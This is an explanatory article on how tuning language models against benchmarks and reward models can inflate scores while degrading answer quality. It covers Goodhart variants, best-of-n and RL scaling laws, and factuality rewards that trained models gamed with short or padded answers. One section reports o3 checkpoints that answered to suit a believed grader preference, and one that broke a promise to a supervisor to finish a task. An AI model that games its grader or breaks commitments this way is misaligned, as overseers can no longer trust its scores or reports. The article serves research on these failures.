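# Proxy over-optimisation: how tuning a model against a benchmark degrades the quality the benchmark measures

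## What does it mean to over-optimise a proxy score?

A proxy score is a number that stands in for a quality nobody can observe directly. For example, nobody can check every answer a language model will give, so developers estimate how often its answers are true by giving it a fixed set of questions and reporting the percentage it gets right. Over-optimisation happens when developers tune the model to raise that percentage and continue even as the answers people receive in ordinary use get worse.

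The target quality is the property one cares about, which here usually means whether a model's answers are true at the time it gives them. The proxy is the measurable score used in its place. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring answers against a list of reference answers, called the answer key. Tuning means any use of a score to change a system, so trying two versions and releasing the higher scorer counts as tuning, while reading a score and leaving the model alone is only measurement.

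Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy for something else. The gap between the two can be wider than it looks. They cite a model that used medical records to predict strokes, and whose best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, not who had actually had one, so the model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care.

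### Three ways to tune

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sorts tuning by whether it changes the model's weights, the choice among its outputs, or its prompt.

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the proxy gives it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The adjustment affects the model's answers to every later question, and inspecting the weights reveals little about what the model has learned.

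Selection does not change a model's weights. In best-of-n, the system generates n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the top scorer is applying the same method to whole models.

The prompt is the text a model receives along with the question, such as instructions, worked examples or saved notes. Prompt tuning is easy to inspect because anyone can read the prompt, but a short addition can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, began adding a few sentences to the prompt in *SimpleQA Verified*, its running test of models on 1,000 factual questions. The sentences told models that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. The share of questions that models declined to answer fell from an average of 15% to under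 1%, with no change to their weights. Epoch AI reports the plain proportion of correct answers, so models can gain from a lucky guess but not from answering "I don't know".

### How factual accuracy becomes a number

The standard design for short answers is SimpleQA, built at OpenAI by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). It has 4,326 questions, most of them obscure, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. The writers also had to find questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong.

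A second language model compares each response with the answer key and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the key lists Wout Weghorst for the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A response that names Weghorst and contradicts nothing in the key is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, as is a response that names Weghorst but hesitantly adds that van Dijk scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

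Wei and colleagues reduce the grades to two percentages. Call c the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a the share it gets right among those it attempts. The headline F-score is their harmonic mean:

F = 2ca / (c + a)

In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest, so a = 28.9 / 65.0 = 44.5% and F = 35.0. GPT-4o's F was only about three points higher, at 38.4. But it answered nearly everything and got 60.8% of the questions wrong, almost 25 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

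The key has errors as well. Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of around 3% after a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions. Some questions had two right answers. For instance, the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and they replaced exact figures with ranges where an exact match made no sense. The old rule marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 when the key had 8,282.

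Such a score measures only what a model can recall unaided, since Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools get nearly everything right. It also covers only questions whose answers do not change, because Wei and colleagues admitted no others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer set of factuality tests from Google, applies the same rule to its recall questions. It allows "Who was the US president in 1995?" because the date fixes the answer. Neither test can show whether a model knows who holds an office today, and a fixed answer key that included such questions would go out of date.

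Long answers need another method, because a biography can be right about the birthplace and wrong about the career. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They then check every statement against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. The score for one answer is

supported facts / all facts in the answer

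and the score for a model is the average over the prompts it responds to. If a biography makes ten claims and Wikipedia supports seven, it scores 70%. Human checkers gave ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023, a score of 58.3%.

Min and colleagues state the assumptions behind the ratio. Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Whether the source supports a fact must be beyond dispute, and the source must not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps these assumptions. "Supported" is also narrower than "true", since a true claim that Wikipedia omits lowers the model's score.

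The measure also does not penalise omissions. If the ten-claim biography were cut to just the date of birth, it would score 100% as long as the date was correct. The average also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and counting those refusals as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a developer tunes copies of one model in three ways, then pays experts to check a large sample of the answers ordinary users get. The figures below are invented.

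| System | Benchmark score | True answers in ordinary use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 50% | |
| Copy A | 70% | 60% | Quality rose, but less than the score |
| Copy B | 70% | 50% | Quality stayed flat |
| Copy C | 70% | 40% | Quality fell |

Someone who sees only the benchmark score cannot tell the copies apart. All three show score inflation, meaning the score rose by more than the quality did, but only Copy C shows over-optimisation in the strict sense.

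People often confuse these cases, but the difference matters in practice. The developer of Copy A has overstated a real improvement, while the developer of Copy C would have done better to leave the model alone. Wahi describes a case like Copy B from a production system in which a language model judged written rationales for defect reports. One revision of the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge preferred. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so the revision exploited the scoring and made the pass rate misleading, but it made nothing worse.

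Wahi's test for over-optimisation compares one step of tuning with the next. Write Ĵ for the average proxy score, J for the average target quality and t for the step. The sign to look for is

Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t)

Under this definition, an over-optimised model can still be better than it was before tuning. If the share of true answers rose from 50% to 65% and then fell to 60% while the score kept rising, the last stretch of tuning made the model worse. Copy A's figures are consistent with this pattern, so comparing results from before and after tuning cannot rule it out.

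None of this means much until someone states the target quality. Epoch AI's guessing prompt is sensible for measuring how much a model can recall, because it gives cautious and confident models the same task. For a user who wants as few false statements as possible, the same prompt could well make the model worse while raising its score. J is also an idealisation. In practice it comes from expert review or a separate test, and Wahi asks researchers to state what that review or test measures instead of treating it as the truth.

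### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than language models. The best-known claim in social scientist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort what it was supposed to monitor.

Campbell called the evidence predominantly anecdotal, but the anecdotes illustrate the problem well. In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. Some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries,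 quite possibly including some he hadn't committed.

Charles Goodhart's version of the idea came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown tended to be worst for the measure a country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers rely on it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some support came later from a 1985 comparison of developed economies, cited in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, in which the targeted measure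 of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the wording the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities. Goodhart made the weaker claim that a relationship between two quantities tends to collapse under control. He was not writing about AI, but his version is arguably more useful for benchmarks, because over-optimisation doesn't change how the score is computed but weakens its relationship with the truth of the answers.

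Thomas and Uminsky link this to machine learning, where training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a numerical cost, so the target is a measure by definition. The analogy with people is limited, because the Texarkana contractors knew what they were doing, while a tuning procedure can over-optimise a flawed proxy simply by keeping whatever scores well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that treats both benchmarks and learned reward scores as proxies under optimisation pressure, does not attribute every failure to a single cause.

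### Two conditions

Tuning can raise a model's proxy score while lowering its quality only if the proxy omits or misjudges something that matters, and only if tuning can produce the behaviour that the proxy misjudges.

A proxy score almost unavoidably omits something. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes scoring as lossy compression, because it reduces many features of an answer to one number and gives quite different behaviours the same score. For example, HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed the existence check 7% of the time and the support check 29.5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A score based only on whether sources exist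 would miss most of these failures.

Misjudgement is different because the proxy measures the right thing but scores it incorrectly. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led prompt tuning to delete correct compliance rules. But an error can mislead only if it changes how the answers rank. A marker who adds five points to every answer gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring answer remains safe.

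How often a tuned model gives answers that the proxy overrates depends on the method and on how much tuning the developer does. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of false but impressive answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the proxy rates that kind above everything else. A user who gets a single answer will almost never see it. Best-of-1,000 sampling, which generates 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, will return such an answer about 63% of the time. Training can make these answers common by raising their probability directly, and so can one badly chosen instruction in a prompt. If the proxy overrates something the untuned model already does half the time, very little tuning is enough to make it more common.

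## Why can a rising score go with falling quality, and when does the fall begin?

When a model is tuned against an imperfect proxy, its score can overstate a real gain in quality, or rise while quality stays flat or falls. The outcome depends largely on the kind of error in the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

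### Four ways to break the link

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a language model scores answers for truth and occasionally gives a false one a high score by accident. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answers will keep many true ones but also some of these false ones, so the selected answers are less accurate than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

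Extremal Goodhart occurs when tuning pushes answers outside the range in which the proxy worked. In ordinary answers, exact detail often goes with truth, because someone who doesn't know the day of a battle will give only the century. A scorer that has learned this pattern will reward detail, and with enough tuning the model starts to make up days, page numbers and middle names. The scorer may have learned too crude a rule from too few examples, but the relationship between proxy and quality can also change past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage.

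In causal Goodhart, tuning changes the score without changing what made the score track quality. Answers with references tend to be more accurate because a writer who gives a reference has usually looked something up. An instruction to add references to every answer produces references without the research behind them. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters grades, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of learning.

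Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from those of the people relying on a measure exploits it. A company that knows customers choose models from a leaderboard can train on the leaderboard's questions, much as the Texarkana contractors taught the items on the final test. The model could also be the adversary if it worked out what its grader rewards and aimed for that. These mechanisms often occur together, but only the adversarial one requires anyone to act strategically.

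### How much of a gain is real?

Noise is the easiest of the four to calculate. Write X for the quality of an answer and Z for the scorer's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Variance, written Var, measures how widely each of them spreads around its average, written E. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with proxy score s:

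E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The bracket is the distance between this score and the average score, and the fraction is the share of that distance due to quality rather than error. If errors vary as much as quality does, the share is one half, so an answer that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, the share is 80%.

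On an invented scale where quality and error both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best of 10 answers has an expected proxy score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Quality and the gap between score and quality both more than double. Under this model, tuning always inflates the score but never lowers expected quality, so regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't explain over-optimisation.

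The marker who adds five points to every answer does no harm here either, because s and E[Z] both rise by five and the bracket stays the same. The same is true in principle of reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than those of the alternatives. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that comparison.

A benchmark error distorts the comparison between models unless it affects them all equally. If a question's answer key is wrong but no model gives the key's answer, every model loses the point and the question is merely wasted. Once tuning can teach a model that answer, the benchmark raises its score for being wrong.

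### When errors are extreme

Normal errors do less harm because very large ones are rare. Suppose an answer on the invented scale has a score of 10. It could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0, which is average, and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second.

If the likelihood of an error of size z instead shrinks only as a power law, 1/z^3.5, an average answer with an error of 10 becomes about 24,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is then a sign of a huge error, and an independent error could have landed on any answer. Selecting for the highest scores therefore returns something close to a random answer.

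A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several combinations of distributions for quality and error. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent errors from an exponential distribution, harder selection raised quality until it levelled off. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, quality rose at first, then fell sharply back to the average of the untuned candidates.

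They also give a rough rule for how strict selection can be before it becomes counterproductive under power-law errors. If the score and the quality have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, selection can be no stricter than about the top half of candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These numbers apply to a simplified model, but they are a good reason not to assume that a high correlation among ordinary answers makes it safe to tune hard.

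Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes by what happens to quality as selection on the score becomes ever stricter:

| Form | Quality under ever stricter selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Heads for its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Heads for its maximum, but the score barely separates the top answers | Normal quality, normal error |
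| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed quality, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Heads for its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where quality is lowest |

The labels are not standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case in which score and quality become negatively correlated among the top candidates. This includes the power-law case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi would call weak even though quality rises and then falls back to where it started.

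In the example of the strong form, errors are no longer assumed to be independent of quality. When the worst answers attract the largest errors, selecting for large errors also selects for bad answers. Surprisingly, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter tail on the error made quality fall faster in their example. So "heavy tails are bad" is a reasonable summary only when errors are independent of quality. For factual answers they often won't be, because the facts don't limit how neat and specific an invented answer can be.

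### The fall can begin early or late

A single factual answer is usually just true or false, and most scoring rules have a maximum, so unlimited errors are an idealisation. Quality can still fall without them. Section 1's false but impressive answer, which turns up once in 1,000 attempts and outscores everything else, is enough. Suppose that the model's other answers are true 50% of the time and plainly false 49.9% of the time, and that the proxy ranks true answers above plainly false ones. Best-of-n then returns the following (the figures are invented):

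| Answers drawn | True | Plainly false | Impressive but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 24.9% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | under 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 63.2% |

The average proxy score rises all the way down the table. The share of true answers peaks at nine draws and drops below its starting point at around 700. Write p for the share of impressive falsehoods in the model's untuned answers. The chance of returning a true answer is

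(1 − p)ⁿ − (½ − p)ⁿ

where the first term is the chance that no impressive falsehood turns up in n draws, and the second is the chance that every draw is plainly false. Extra draws help at first because they avoid the plain falsehoods. Once those have almost disappeared, there is nothing left to gain and the rare error takes over.

If the impressive falsehood occurs once in a million attempts instead, accuracy peaks only slightly later, at about 19 draws rather than nine. But it then declines so slowly that it doesn't fall back to 50% until nearly 700,000 draws. If the proxy overrates more than a quarter of the model's untuned answers, even the second draw lowers accuracy. So when quality begins to fall can be a poor guide to how much damage further tuning will do.

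In theory, quality can follow other curves too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise followed by a fall as an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but this can't hold for every proxy, since a constant error never causes a fall. Wahi's summary of the paper's analysis lists steady improvement, a rise then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case numerically, without a proof, in which quality rose, fell and then rose above its earlier peak. A developer therefore can't predict the rest of the curve from a dip in quality alone.

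### The experiment that measured the curve

Gao and colleagues measured the curve for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Doing this with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) and treated its scores as the truth.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each. Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As they optimised further, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

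They measured how much they had optimised using KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after tuning and its probability before, averaged over the answers the tuned system gives. A KL of 0 means nothing has changed, and a KL of 4 means a typical answer has become about e⁴, or 55, times as likely. For best-of-n, they used the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms.

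Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the untuned model. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial benefit of tuning, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

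With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 or about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws the KL is about 10 and the gain has dropped to 0.66. The gain reaches zero at a KL of 16, which would take about 24 million draws. Under this law, quality evidently falls quite slowly with best-of-n, because each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 to the KL.

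Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had steadily smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Among the models being tuned, one with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

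Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

They also connect the curve to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. Noise can account for the part of the proxy's gain that never shows up in the gold score, but under the normal model it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which tuning moves answers away from the kind the proxy learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise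 in their data.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model that supplied its training labels. They say their experiment does not measure a second gap, between those labels and what people actually intend. If the gold model had given high scores to confident falsehoods, the experiment would have counted them as good answers.

### Can a KL penalty prevent the fall?

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold score. It acted much like early stopping, because training settled at a lower KL that developers could also have reached by ending an unpenalised run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

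Stopping early still helps a lot if the developer stops at the right point. The developer can't find that point from the penalty, and in one situation the penalty barely restrains the model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than before. It can do this by very occasionally producing an absurdly overrated answer. Suppose that an answer with a reward of 1,000 comes up once in a billion attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The average reward rises by 1, while the KL divergence is roughly 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014. For comparison, picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the errors are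 light-tailed and independent of quality, quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty loosens.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high rewards, but it turned up little. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the reward by about 0.03, with a KL of 13.35. These results are reassuring about that particular failure, but light tails in the reward are not enough to make tuning safe. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiment.

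### How far to tune

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from MIT published in September 2026, ask how the safe amount of tuning depends on the data behind the proxy. Let M be the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy and K the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The gain in quality that tuning can attain grows roughly as

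√min(log M, K)

Two separate limits produce the minimum. The first is on how far the system can move. If quality follows a normal distribution, a system that stays within a KL divergence of K from the original can't raise average quality by more than a constant multiple of √K. The second is on the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the labels can only find the best of those 2M answers, which exceeds the average by an amount that grows as √(log M).

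The practical advice is to let the tuning budget K grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused. Once K exceeds log M, no information is left to use, and further tuning risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The formula describes the best attainable gain, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve turns down, though a careless optimiser can still do worse.

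The returns on extra data are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about three to ten times as many draws in best-of-n. The range comes from a gap between the upper limit Aouad and colleagues proved and the construction they used to approach it. Nobody knows the law's constants in advance for a new task, so a developer would first have to find the peak with an independent check of quality and could then use the law to scale from there.

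To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the value of n, up to 8,192 draws, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. However, plain log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore much stronger for slow logarithmic growth than for the exact square root. They used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and training of the model's weights to future work.

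### When the model takes the grader into account

Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial Goodhart to affect their results, because their models weren't powerful enough to carry out a strategy against the proxy. They warned that their laws might break down for models powerful enough to do so.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, studied versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

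Behaviour like that is hard to measure by telling a model what the grader prefers, because the model may treat this as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned that the grader prefers, the grader's supposed preference is driving the behaviour. The contrast with leadership matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users share it.

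The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the same experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then couldn't complete its coding task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

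Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average from early to late training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked whether late versions were simply better at absorbing the invented documents, along with several other explanations, and found that none could fully explain the growth.

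Nobody measured quality against KL in the o3 experiment, so it doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' curves fail for newer models, but it does weaken one reason for trusting them. A model that responds to beliefs about its grader can find a scoring error by reasoning about what the grader probably checks, whereas best-of-n finds it only if a random draw happens to exploit it. Even if an error is so rare that thousands of random draws would be unlikely to exploit it, its rarity may offer much less protection against such a model.

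### From reward models to fixed benchmarks

Most of this evidence concerns learned reward models, not factual benchmarks, but random error has the same effect on both. A test with a limited number of questions measures accuracy with some random error, so the highest score among many versions of a model will overstate how good that version is. Errors that affect every version equally are still harmless. A language model that grades the answers can have the same blind spots as a reward model.

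But a fixed test can fail in a way that a reward model usually doesn't. A reward model will score any answer to any question, so a developer can keep tuning on fresh questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has 1,000 correct responses, and a model can learn those without getting better at anything else. Learning the particular examples instead of the general task is called overfitting. Gao and colleagues describe it as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Experiments that use a factuality score as the reward fall in between, since the scorer can mark new answers but must check them with a fixed source or method.

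These numerical laws don't carry over to benchmarks. We can't use α and β from Gao and colleagues' reward models to work out how far a model can be tuned on SimpleQA before its quality falls. The proof of the MIT law is about comparisons used to train a scorer. A memorised answer key doesn't behave like such a scorer, so M shouldn't be read as the number of test questions. A benchmark score also stops rising at 100%, once the model has learned every answer in the key, although continued training may still change what the model says about everything else.

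The test also differs from the world in which people use the model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that a fixed test can't measure how a system changes its surroundings after release. They simulated 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. The measure used to choose a version underestimated this drift, although its correlation with the true goal was 0.8 across the versions. The version that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have got 56,539 on the goal.

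The simulation is deliberately simple and isn't presented as strong evidence about real systems. For questions of fact, the correct answer can change regardless of what the model does. After an election or a resignation, a model tuned to match the old answer key will score well on it for giving an answer that is no longer true.

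## What does a model learn when a factuality score is its reward?

Gao and colleagues tuned models against learned reward models, which can only detect the typical features of good answers. A model can raise a factuality score without giving people better answers, although the score seems safer as a reward because it checks each answer against outside evidence. Researchers discovered the shortcuts that make this possible one at a time.

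Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model, to write more accurate long answers. Their reward relied on VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that counts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results instead of Wikipedia. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to score an answer, so they rebuilt it to take under five seconds.

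Training began with a supervised stage, in which the model imitated its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 questions. Reinforcement learning followed on another 4,000. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Write S for the number of supported claims in an answer and T for the number of all its claims. The full reward was

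reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

or −1 if the answer didn't follow the required format. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and this preference count.

### Short answers, then irrelevant ones

Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out, so a model rewarded for precision alone can score well by saying little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that models trained this way gave much shorter and less detailed answers, as earlier studies had found.

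Rewarding the number of true claims removes the advantage of a very short answer, but it makes padding worthwhile. Suppose someone asks for a biography and the model can write any of these answers (the figures are invented):

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biography | 6 | 10 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Date of birth only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
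| The six supported claims only | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.86 |
| Ordinary biography plus 40 true claims about something else | 46 | 50 | 92% | 0.90 |

The extra 1 in the denominator is enough to make the date of birth the worst choice. But the padded biography, which still contains all four errors, scores higher than the one with its errors removed, and the detail term would increase the difference.

In early experiments, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise by VeriScore's standards but almost useless to anyone who wanted to know about Wildes.

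### What each part of the reward did

To separate these effects, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions of the model using different parts of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
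|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

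Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the best two factuality figures of any run with so small a weight on detail, but also the lowest win rate in the table. Many of the additional claims in the answers were general statements with little bearing on the question. Someone who looked only at VeriScore would have picked this version.

When precision alone was the reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because S/(T + 1) slightly favours longer answers at the same precision. The win rate still fell, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute to less relevant facts.

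Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as ten points of precision, while doubling the number of supported claims adds only about 0.007 through the detail term at λ = 0.01. The main model uses precision and relevance and sets the weight on detail to zero.

The six benchmarks cover different kinds of long answer. LongFact has questions about particular objects and concepts, Biography has prompts for the lives of people with Wikipedia pages, and FAVA and AlpacaFact contain information requests. The prompts in Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard are especially hard for models. The main model's precision rose on all six benchmarks, including from 25.9% to 47.1% on Biography and from 22.2% to 54.8% on Factory-Hard. But its win rate on Factory-Hard was only 47.1%, meaning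 that GPT-4o chose the untrained model's less accurate answers slightly more often.

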